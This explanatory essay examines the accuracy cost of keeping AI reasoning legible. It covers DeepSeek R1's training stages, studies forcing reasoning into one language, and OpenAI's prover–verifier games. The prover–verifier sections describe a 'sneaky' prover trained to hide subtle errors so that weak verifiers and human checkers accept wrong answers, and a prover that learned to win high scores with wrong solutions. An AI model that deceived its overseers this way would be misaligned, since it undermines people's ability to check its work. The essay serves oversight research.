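DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero attempt each several times. DeepSeek kept the attempts with a correct final answer and a readable format. It used software to compare mathematical expressions and simple rules to reject repetition and mixed languages.

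Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek used their versions as examples to prompt a language model to rewrite more of the data in the same way, and people then checked the results. To remove any remaining language mixing, DeepSeek told its V3 model to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." V3 also wrote a tidy solution to follow each chain of reasoning, because R1-Zero had usually given only the final answer after its reasoning. DeepSeek instructed V3 not to add any reasoning to these solutions that was not in the original.

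The rewriting changed the voice as well as the language. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The friendlier voice makes the reasoning more pleasant to read but doesn't make errors easier to find. DeepSeek acknowledges that this voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and stresses that the lively style is mostly the company's design.

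DeepSeek also concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", so rewriting it could reduce accuracy by removing something useful. To measure that loss, DeepSeek could have fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original chains and another on their rewritten versions, then given both the same reinforcement learning. Its published ablation varies only the language reward, so it doesn't measure any accuracy lost through rewriting.

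### Scores at each stage of R1's training

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes DeepSeek's remedy for R1-Zero's mixed languages as an additional stage of reinforcement learning with a language-consistency reward. This makes R1 sound like R1-Zero with one more round of training. In fact DeepSeek went back to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and did so twice:

- **Dev1** is the base model after fine-tuning on the cold-start examples.
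- **Dev2** is Dev1 after reinforcement learning with the language-consistency reward.
- **Dev3** is the base model again, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were correct reasoning samples generated after the first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek removed chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation.
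- **R1** is Dev3 after a second round of reinforcement learning, which kept the language reward and, in its last 400 steps, added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for all of these models, and the table shows four of the tests. CNMO is the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, and GPQA Diamond is the set of graduate-level science questions that Jose used.

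| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | R1 minus R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.9 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | −9.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | −4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | +15.9 |

R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on two of these tests and higher on the other two, but readability was not the only difference between the models. The pattern is also the reverse of the ablation, in which coding was the weak point. The large gain on LiveCodeBench more likely came from the great deal of extra programming material in R1's training than from readable prose. The set used for Dev3 included more than 200,000 coding examples.

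#### The fall at Dev1

Dev1 has the lowest mathematics scores in the table, 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30.1 points below on CNMO. DeepSeek had not yet used the language reward at that stage. One reader's notes, *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, speculate that the reward weakened the model's reasoning, but they compare R1-Zero with Dev2, so their comparison includes the earlier drop. During the stage that introduced the reward, scores rose by 15.0 points on AIME, 15.9 on CNMO, 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 6.0 on LiveCodeBench. These gains don't prove that the reward did not hurt accuracy, since the scores might have risen further without it.

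DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set. This is plausible, because Dev1 had only imitated thousands of examples, while R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Dev1 started from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, so its lower score doesn't reflect a loss of abilities it once had. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began, and training on a few thousand readable examples raised that most of the way to R1-Zero's score.

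#### Unequal training

The score differences between Dev2 and R1-Zero also can't be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost by keeping reasoning readable, because the two models had different starting points and DeepSeek did not train them equally. They still seem to be the best pair for comparing constrained and unconstrained training, since both came straight out of long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Dev2 scores 3.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, or about 6% of the 62.3 points that R1-Zero gained. It scores 14.2 points lower on CNMO and 13.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

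One known difference between R1-Zero and the first round of reinforcement learning for R1 is the length limit. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, while R1's limit stayed at 32,768. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped when its limit doubled. Some of R1-Zero's lead on hard mathematics may therefore come from practice at longer reasoning, which is unrelated to readability.

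DeepSeek also used different amounts of compute to train the two models, about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and about 41,000 for R1, not counting the 5,000 used to create the fine-tuning data. But R1 benefited from the earlier training because R1-Zero had generated the reasoning in its cold-start examples, so it is hard to say what equal training would mean for the two models.

#### What the later stages add

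Dev3 was trained from the base model solely by imitating filtered, readable reasoning chains. It scored 78.1% on AIME, about the same as R1-Zero. Readable reasoning is evidently good enough for that level of accuracy on AIME, at least once another model has found the solutions. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find equally good solutions under a readability constraint.

R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO. DeepSeek's base model had learned from text up to July 2024, before CNMO 2024 but after AIME 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but acknowledges that paraphrases could have survived, so CNMO is the safer test of new problem-solving. If DeepSeek posed the CNMO questions in Chinese, a language constraint would also matter most there, because the mixing that Li, Xin and colleagues observed was nearly all Chinese reasoning switching into English.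 The language-consistency reward could therefore have lowered R1's score and contributed to the 9.3-point gap. R1-Zero's longer limit and longer training could equally account for all of it.

The smaller gaps are less significant. R1's 1.9-point lead on AIME is less than one problem, and its 4.3-point deficit on GPQA Diamond is eight or nine questions out of 198.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, tested both models on ARC-AGI-1. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15%. Independent testing rules out selective evaluation by DeepSeek, but the models' training still differed in more than the language-consistency reward. Both models also failed about 85% of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about problems they can usually solve.

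### Mismatched AIME scores

Published accounts disagree about whether R1 is better or worse than R1-Zero at mathematics, partly because they use different scores for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint reported a pass@1 of 71.0% on AIME for R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the *Nature* paper updated that preprint. The *Nature* paper reports 77.9% for R1-Zero, and both versions report 79.8% for R1.

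| R1-Zero's AIME score | How DeepSeek measured it | Apparent change in R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 71.0% | Pass@1, January 2025 | +8.8 points |
| 77.9% | Pass@1, revised version | +1.9 points |
| 86.7% | Majority vote | −6.9 points |

The revision also changes how Dev2 compares with R1-Zero. Dev2's 74.0% is 3.0 points above R1-Zero's old score but 3.9 points below the new one. According to the January version, carefully designed cold-start data led to better performance than R1-Zero's. The old AIME score supports that claim more strongly than the new one does.

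R1-Zero's longer responses late in training may explain the higher score. DeepSeek also raised R1-Zero's reported GPQA Diamond score from 73.3% to 75.8%, but its scores on MATH-500 (another mathematics test), LiveCodeBench and Codeforces (a programming-competition site) did not change. DeepSeek may therefore have retested the model on some tests and kept the old results for others. If so, the R1-Zero column in the stage table combines scores from different versions of the model, which is another reason not to read its comparisons too closely.

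The apparent loss of 6.9 points comes from comparing R1-Zero's majority-vote score, 86.7%, with R1's pass@1 score, 79.8%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) mistakenly attributes the 86.7% to a change in the reinforcement learning, then presents the 79.8% in a discussion of what DeepSeek gave up for readability.

Majority voting can raise a score by much more than 6.9 points. In the January results, it raised R1-Zero's score from 71.0% to 86.7% and the 7B distilled model's from 55.5% to 83.3%. The same faulty comparison, of majority votes with single answers, would put the 7B model 3.5 points ahead of R1.

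## What have other attempts to fix the language of reasoning cost?

When researchers outside DeepSeek have restricted a model's reasoning to one language or script, the effect on accuracy has ranged from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 24. Much of this variation depends on the language. Most reasoning models work best in English or Chinese, and restricting them to either usually lowers accuracy only a little, though restricting them to Hindi or Ukrainian can lower it a lot.

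Some groups blocked all but one language while a finished model was writing, and some used the prompt to steer it toward a chosen language. Others rewarded the model for using that language during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did in the 7B experiment where coding scores fell slightly. Only this last method measures a legibility tax, because the model can learn under the constraint.

### Blocking other languages as the model writes

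A language model generates each token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and choosing one based on those probabilities. Researchers can set the probability of every token in an unwanted language to zero, so the model can't produce them. This requires no training.

Li, Xin and colleagues blocked English words outside formulas in QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that mixed English into most of its Chinese answers. Its accuracy on the 500 competition problems in Chinese fell by 5.6 points, from 90.6% to about 85%, which means roughly 75 wrong answers instead of 47. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0017).

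The same restriction raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model is slightly more accurate on these questions in Chinese than in English, probably because its training data included similar ones in Chinese. It still tends to switch to English, and the team concludes that switching lowers its accuracy on these questions.

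The team also compared the model's answers with and without individual language switches at 2,670 points in the Gaokao answers where it switched, or plausibly could have. About 76% of the switches made no difference, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 10% did the opposite. Some of these changes are probably chance, since altering one word can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning, whatever the language.

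They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which language switches would help. Using it to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. The gains varied a lot between random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. If the gains are real, a complete ban on mixing languages removes some useful switches along with the harmful ones.

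#### Logic puzzles in six languages

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested a wider set of languages. They gave three models distilled from R1, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, puzzles about working out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They blocked scripts rather than languages, because English and French share many tokens while the Latin and Hindi scripts share none. They restricted only the reasoning, so the models could write the final answer in any script. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

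| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |

Restricting a model to the puzzle's script changed accuracy by two points or less in five of the six languages. In Hindi, the model lost most of its ability to solve the puzzles. But some of the small changes are weak evidence about the effect of language. A model limited to Latin script can answer a French puzzle by reasoning in English, and a model limited to Japanese script can still write Chinese because Japanese uses Chinese characters. Hindi is a much better test because neither English nor Chinese uses its script.

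The table also has large gains. Forcing the models to reason about Hindi puzzles in Latin script raised accuracy from 35% to 59%, and accuracy on Japanese and Arabic puzzles rose by 21 and 14 points. Here consistency and accuracy improved together. Someone who reads English but not Hindi would probably also find this reasoning easier to follow than the original mixture, though a Hindi speaker who doesn't read English would not.

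To see why the models prefer Latin script, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates the activity in each layer of a model into the token it most resembles. When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the intermediate layers and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. This fits the idea that the model works in something close to English and converts to Hindi at the end. The models also mixed languages more on harder puzzles, so a ban on mixing changes the reasoning most on the hardest ones.

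These results may not hold for larger models. The full-size R1, without restrictions, solved at least 88% of the Hindi puzzles at every level of difficulty, while the three distilled models averaged 35%, but the team did not test R1 with its script restricted. One result for the 32-billion-parameter model is hard to explain. On Arabic puzzles it scored 37% in Arabic script and 45% in Chinese characters, but 81% when it could use both scripts. Neither of the other models improved in this way, which suggests blocking tokens can affect a model for reasons unrelated to how well it knows a language.

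### Asking for a language in the prompt

A gentler method is to tell the model which language to reason in. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, giving six models questions in 11 languages. The questions came from two years of AIME, from GPQA and from MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school mathematics problems.

The models often did not follow the instruction. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter R1 distill used the requested language 46% of the time. It nearly always wrote English when asked for French, and usually Chinese when asked for Japanese. So the team began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language saying that it would think in that language. Compliance on AIME rose to 98%. The table shows accuracy with the instruction alone and with the added sentence.

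| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distill, 1.5B | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| R1 distill, 7B | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1 distill, 14B | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1 distill, 32B | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

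Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was the largest R1 distill, which gained 1.5 points on the easy MGSM problems. Qi and colleagues report that the loss shrinks as models get larger. On AIME, that is roughly true of the relative loss, since the 7B distill lost 52% of its accuracy and the 32B distill lost 33%. But in percentage points the two lost about the same (9.1 and 8.5), and the 14B model lost more than either.

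These averages cover every pairing of a question's language with a reasoning language, including some that few users would want, such as an English question with reasoning in Telugu. The loss of accuracy from reasoning in the user's own language could be quite different from the average. Reasoning in English gave higher accuracy even when the question was in another language.

The team also fine-tuned the 7B distill on 100 translated worked examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Compliance with the target language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on all the tests. Using 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy. This experiment trained the model under a language constraint, but only on a small number of examples and by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The team did not fine-tune a comparison model on 100 English examples,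 so some of the loss could come from the fine-tuning itself or from machine translation errors.

### Why constraints on a finished model can overstate the cost

QwQ and the R1 distills learned to reason mostly in English and Chinese. Blocking tokens or inserting a sentence stops them from reasoning that way but doesn't train them to reason in another.

Suppose a model reasoning in Chinese is about to write "undefined", with 90% of the probability on that word and the rest spread over several Chinese tokens. If a researcher blocks the English word, the model has to use one of those unlikely tokens instead. The resulting phrase may be awkward or slightly wrong, and later steps build on it. A model trained under the same restriction would have practised the Chinese phrasing, and reinforcement learning would have favoured the versions that led to correct answers. Li, Xin and colleagues acknowledge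 that their hard restriction may itself lower performance.

Tests on finished models could also underestimate the cost of training under a constraint. A finished model has already explored freely in its best language, and may carry over strategies that a model restricted from the start might never find. An overestimate is still more likely, because the finished model hasn't practiced reasoning in the imposed language. The tests do measure what a developer would lose by imposing a language on an existing model.

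### Rewarding a language during training

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) provides the most direct evidence from training. It used GRPO to train small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, translated into five languages. The main result, which it calls "cross-lingual collapse", is that as accuracy rises, the model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its original training data, even though every question is in another language.

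The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B trained on Ukrainian problems. Between about steps 100 and 250, it switched from reasoning in Ukrainian to English, and its accuracy rose sharply. Over the whole run, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, and by the end 0.3% of the model's words were in Ukrainian.

The researchers then repeated the training with a language reward. They added half the proportion of Ukrainian words to the score for correctness, so a correct answer reasoned in Ukrainian scored 1.5, a correct one in English 1.0 and a wrong one in Ukrainian 0.5. They also tried giving a fixed bonus to attempts at least half in Ukrainian, discarding attempts that were mostly in English, sampling at a lower temperature, and training on four languages at once.

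| Training on the Ukrainian problems | Accuracy | Words in Ukrainian | Share of gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Reward for the proportion of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% | 49% |
| Fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian text | 62.1% | 85.0% | 51% |
| Discarding mostly English attempts | 63.8% | 88.0% | 42% |
| Temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 31% |
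| Adding Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5% | 79.6% | 43% |

The proportion reward lowered the model's score by 8.4 points, about half of what the model gained from training on correctness alone. The model still scored 8.7 points higher than before training. The researchers report one score for each method, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little, but all five methods lowered the score by at least 5 points.

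The losses were larger on harder problems. On a Ukrainian version of MATH-500, the model started at 35.6% and reached 47.6% when it could switch to English. With a lower temperature it reached only 37.4%, giving up 85% of the gain. The model trained on four languages scored 33.2%, below its starting point. The researchers do not report MATH-500 scores for the language reward.

This is a much larger loss of accuracy than DeepSeek's ablation suggests, but there was also far more language drift for the reward to prevent. Without the reward, DeepSeek's 7B model drifted only modestly, while the Llama model stopped using Ukrainian almost completely.

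Most of the forgone gain would probably have come from using skills the model already had in English. The researchers checked this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on Chinese problems, which also switched to English. Before training, it could solve 35.8% of the test problems in English but not Chinese. After training, that share fell to 9.9%, and the share it could solve in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. The model had mainly learned to answer Chinese questions by using its existing skills in English. A language reward blocks that shortcut, so the model has to become better at reasoning in the target language.

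#### Rewards that put language before correctness

Other groups use stricter rewards. In *LANG* (2026), an attempt scores 1 if its answer is correct, its format is right, and its reasoning and answer are both in the question's language, and 0 otherwise. *R3S* (2026) gives a correct answer 0 if the reasoning is in the wrong language, but gives a wrong answer 0.1 if its language and format are right and it does not repeat itself.

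For example, a model might make four well-formed attempts at a Hindi question. It reasons in English and answers correctly in two of them, and reasons in Hindi and answers incorrectly in the other two. The table shows how each reward would treat these attempts.

| Reward | Correct, in English | Wrong, in Hindi | Attempts that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's | 1 | 1 | Neither |
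| Half-weight reward from the Ukrainian experiment | 1 | 0.5 | Correct, in English |
| *LANG* | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| *R3S* | 0 | 0.1 | Wrong, in Hindi |

GRPO rescales reward gaps to the same size, so even the 0.1 gap in *R3S* pushes the model strongly towards wrong answers in the right language on questions like this one. That may be worthwhile early on, if the model has to start writing Hindi before it can learn to reason well in it. *R3S* also trains the model on English reasoning and on checking translations, where only correctness counts. *Think Natively* (2025) addresses weak reasoning in the target language differently, by adding a reward for chains that match the model's reasoning in English. These designs differ so much that the accuracy lost with one language reward is a poor guide to the accuracy lost with another.

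*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) points out that a language reward works only if the starting model already uses the target language at least sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a more favourable result for Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral. It says that Mistral used a language reward and a small amount of multilingual data to make the model's reasoning much more consistent in language, with "minimal performance degradation". Without a number, this is as hard to interpret as DeepSeek's "slight degradation". The paper also gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy from any single-language rule. Its own method has the model try each problem in several languages during training, which raised average accuracy on MGSM by 6.6% over the same training algorithm without it.

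### How the cost depends on the target language

A language reward should lower accuracy only slightly if the model would have stayed in the target language without it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* shows how often that happens. The table gives results for two models rewarded only for correctness during training. Each gain is the increase in accuracy on GSM8K in that language.

| Language | Llama-3.2-3B: gain | Words in the target language | Qwen2.5-1.5B: gain | Words in the target language |
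|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.4 points | 94.1% | 1.3 points | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 6.6 points | 96.4% | 7.5 points | 95.8% |
| Korean | 14.5 points | 82.4% | 3.5 points | 94.3% |
| Thai | 16.3 points | 84.1% | 31.7 points | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 17.1 points | 0.3% | 4.9 points | 99.3% |

The researchers conclude that models drift most in languages with little training data. That fits Chinese and Japanese, which Llama and Qwen both stayed in. But Llama drifted from Ukrainian and not Thai, while Qwen drifted from Thai and not Ukrainian, so the loss in accuracy depends on the combination of model and language. A model can also improve a great deal without leaving the target language. Llama gained almost as much in Thai as it did in Ukrainian, where it switched to English. OLMo2-1B, whose training data were mostly English, drifted from all five languages and gained between 27 and 45 points.

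The researchers tested a language reward directly in Korean, where drift was mild. They trained Qwen on Korean GSM8K with and without the reward, then tested it on general-knowledge questions in Korean. With the reward, the share of Korean words rose from 71.6% to 75.2% and accuracy fell from 31.5% to 31.0%. The half-point difference is too small to be meaningful, and both scores are low enough that the test may not be very sensitive.

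A developer who needs readable reasoning but doesn't mind which language it is in can avoid much of this loss of accuracy by choosing English. *GRPO Beyond English* compares rewarding a model for reasoning in English with rewarding it for reasoning in the language of the question. Both rewards worked on the languages used in training. About 91% of attempts were in English under the first reward, and 95% were in the question's language under the second. The researchers found that reasoning in English performed better and could partly make up for weak reasoning in the question's language.

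Rewarding models for reasoning in the user's language also generalised poorly. Models trained on one language and tested on others reasoned in the language of the question only 35% of the time and in their training language 51% of the time. A developer serving users in many languages would probably need to train on many of them.

The difficulty of the training problems can change how much accuracy a model loses by keeping its reasoning in a given language, even when the model and language stay the same. Qwen kept 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 training steps on grade-school problems. With harder problems added to the training set, the share on the same test fell to 14.5%. On MATH-500 it fell from 86.5% to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The harder problems probably account for some of that improvement, since fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same mixture reached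 30.9% accuracy with 94.5% of words in Korean. But a model that keeps to Korean on simple arithmetic may still become much more accurate by using English on hard problems.

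## How large is the legibility tax in prover–verifier training?

The best-known measurement of the legibility tax is about 20 percentage points. A model trained to write solutions that a weaker model could check solved about 60% of grade-school math problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. Training for checkable solutions improved accuracy by roughly half as much as training for correctness alone.

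Kirchner and colleagues ran this experiment at OpenAI in 2024. Their constraint was much more demanding than a rule about language. The model's solutions had to convince a weak verifier that was learning to reject solutions written to fool it.

### How the training works

The team used grade-school word problems with known answers and added 100,000 similar problems generated with ChatGPT. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used in learning to predict text. The team first fine-tuned both models lightly on mathematics, including derivations written by people. It then trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

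Training proceeds in rounds, and each round begins with the verifier. It reads a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and gives each one a score, V, which can be any number. For a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, the scores imply a probability that the right one is better:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_right − V_wrong))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a score 2 points higher for the correct solution gives 88%. Training adjusts the verifier to raise this probability. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, so nobody has to grade the individual steps.

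The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. A single model plays two roles, set by the prompt. In the helpful role, it must explain every step and give the answer. In the sneaky role, the prompt also tells it to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out. The reward favours convincing solutions that are right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

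For the next round, the team adds some of the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training data and resets both models to their starting weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. The new verifier trains on examples of the tricks that fooled the last one, so the prover has to find different tricks.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) uses a math problem to show how the sneaky solutions changed. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it did all the multiplication correctly but multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader has to compare the solution with the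 question to catch the second error.

Kirchner and colleagues found the same trend when GPT-4 graded short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average portion became more valid over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution stayed very poor, because the flaws had become isolated mistakes in otherwise sound work.

#### No tax in the idealised game

The team also analysed an idealised version of this game, in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the prover then responds as well as it can in both roles. They proved that this game has a stable outcome if and only if completeness and soundness can both hold. Their version of completeness requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem, so the ideal outcome has no legibility tax.

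The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models are much more limited, and training may not find the best function even when a model could represent it, so the theorem gives no estimate of the tax in practice. It does mean that any loss comes from the limits of the models and the training, since the game itself doesn't require a prover to give up correctness for checkability.

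### The reward

The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, and subtracting the batch's mean score from each gives a relative score, V′. The reward for a solution is then

R = c × h × V′ if V′ is above 0, and R = −1 otherwise,

where c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

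The table shows this calculation for four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father. The sneaky prover actually gave the two wrong answers, but the scores are invented. The mean score is 0.6.

| Solution | Score V | Relative score V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, every step explained | 2.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 75, from using the wrong number | 1.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
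| 45, with steps missing | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| 36, from faulty multiplication | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the right answer with missing steps gets −1, the same as the obviously wrong answer and less than the plausible wrong one. Reinforcement learning will therefore make the correct solution less likely. If all four solutions had been right, the ones with below-average scores would still have received −1. Training therefore keeps pushing the prover to be more convincing even on problems it already solves every time.

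Prover–verifier training could reduce accuracy, for example, when the prover can solve a hard problem only by reasoning that the verifier finds unconvincing. Outcome reward would reinforce that reasoning, but the prover–verifier reward discourages it whenever another attempt, even a wrong one, scores better.

The ordering also violates a condition of the team's theorem, which requires every solution that fits its role to receive a higher reward than every solution that doesn't. The team deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went better that way.

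#### Two alternatives

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first. A solution that fits its role receives its verifier score, and any other solution receives −2. In the helpful role, the four solutions above would receive 2.0, −2, 0.2 and −2, so both correct solutions would score higher than both incorrect ones. This reward looks better for accuracy, but training with it did not make the verifier steadily harder to fool.

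The team attributes this to the two roles quickly settling into different styles. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier can do well by recognising the style without learning to find errors. With this reward, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training. With signed relative convincingness, it could do so at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. The team did not have people judge solutions from the correctness-first version, so its legibility tax is unknown.

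A third version had no roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. The prover eventually learned to write wrong solutions that scored highly, and the team stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. More rounds generally delayed this collapse, and larger verifiers let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy before it. But people judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier ones. This evidence is weak because it comes from the pilot study in which ten trainers saw the rounds in order, but it suggests that satisfying a small verifier doesn't automatically make text easier for people to check.

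### What happened without the verifier

For comparison, the team trained the same starting model on correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answers. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions were hitting the maximum length.

Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the starting model and from this baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told to overlook awkward language and focus on the math. One sample problem is to find the total weight of five animals and their container, with most of the weights given only relative to another animal's. The solution reaches the correct total of 260 pounds, but it contains the claim that the pink frog "is a green toad" and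 adds up the weights in a long, tangled chain of equations.

Human judges reliably told right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with the baseline's. OpenAI reports that judges made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The axis for human accuracy in the main plot runs from 65% to 85%. If all the results lie within that range, judges were wrong about 15–20% of the time on the less optimised, more readable solutions and about 27–35% on the highly optimised ones. Guessing would be wrong half the time, because the team used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

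Some of those errors may be rejections of solutions that reached the right answer through a garbled derivation. The experiment defines a correct solution by its final answer, while the contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, so such rejections would presumably count as wrong. They would still mislead someone deciding whether to trust the answer, but they are less dangerous than accepting a wrong answer.

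### What the helpful prover kept

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, its solutions remained coherent, and judges became faster and more accurate at checking them. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were as legible.

Legibility rose over the rounds and ended at the starting model's level, so the early rounds must have been less legible than the starting model. Checkability training preserved the readability of human-style mathematics but did not improve it. The style did change. On the problem about Shawna's father, the starting model wrote two short lines of working and the answer. After five rounds, the prover introduced each calculation, stated the relevant fact from the question, and then did the sum.

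The prover learned to satisfy a small language model without any human judgements in its training, yet people also found the results easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising, and it makes the method interesting for oversight.

The training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving. In the pilot study, trainers caught a fairly high share of its wrong solutions, but the share fell over the rounds. Although the pilot's design makes this trend uncertain, practice should have made the trainers better at spotting errors, so only fatigue could have produced a false decline.

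### The size of the loss

Kirchner and colleagues plot their accuracies but don't print the values. The figures of 60% and 80% come from Kim and Lee, who presumably read them from the plots. Both fit the main plot, whose model-accuracy axis runs from 30% to 90%. If each reading could be off by two percentage points, the tax is between 16 and 24 points.

The starting model's accuracy has to be inferred from OpenAI's statement that the method achieved half of the improvement seen when training for correctness alone. If 60% is halfway between the starting accuracy and 80%, the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. "Half" may be rounded, and if the true fraction was between 45% and 55%, the starting accuracy was between about 36% and 44%.

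The share of the gain forgone is then 20 / (80 − 40), or 50%. This share comes directly from the statement used to work out the 40%, so it would still be about half even if the readings from the plot were slightly wrong. For the same reason, it is not an independent check on the 60% and 80%.

The table compares this result with the experiment in which a language reward kept a small Llama model reasoning in Ukrainian.

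| Measure | Checkable to a small verifier | Language reward, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | about 40% | 53.8% |
| Trained for correctness alone | about 80% | 70.9% |
| Trained with the constraint | about 60% | 62.5% |
| Loss in points | 20 | 8.4 |
| Relative loss | 25% | 12% |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Share of gain forgone | 50% | 49% |

The loss in points was more than twice as large in the prover–verifier experiment as in the other, but each constraint removed about half of the gain from correctness training. That gain was about 40 points in the prover–verifier experiment and 17 in the other. The similar shares are probably a coincidence, since the models, problems and constraints had little in common. Still, the 20-point loss is large partly because correctness training had raised accuracy so much.

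Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. With 1,000 test problems and one answer per problem from each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the main results come from one prover–verifier pair. Kim and Lee also found a large loss of accuracy when they repeated this kind of training with much smaller models, as a baseline for an experiment with a separate translator model.

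#### Does the better checking make up for it?

The checkable model made about twice as many mistakes as the baseline, but people made nearly twice as many errors when checking the baseline's solutions as when checking the checkable model's. A rough calculation shows how these two effects combine for someone who uses only the solutions they judge correct.

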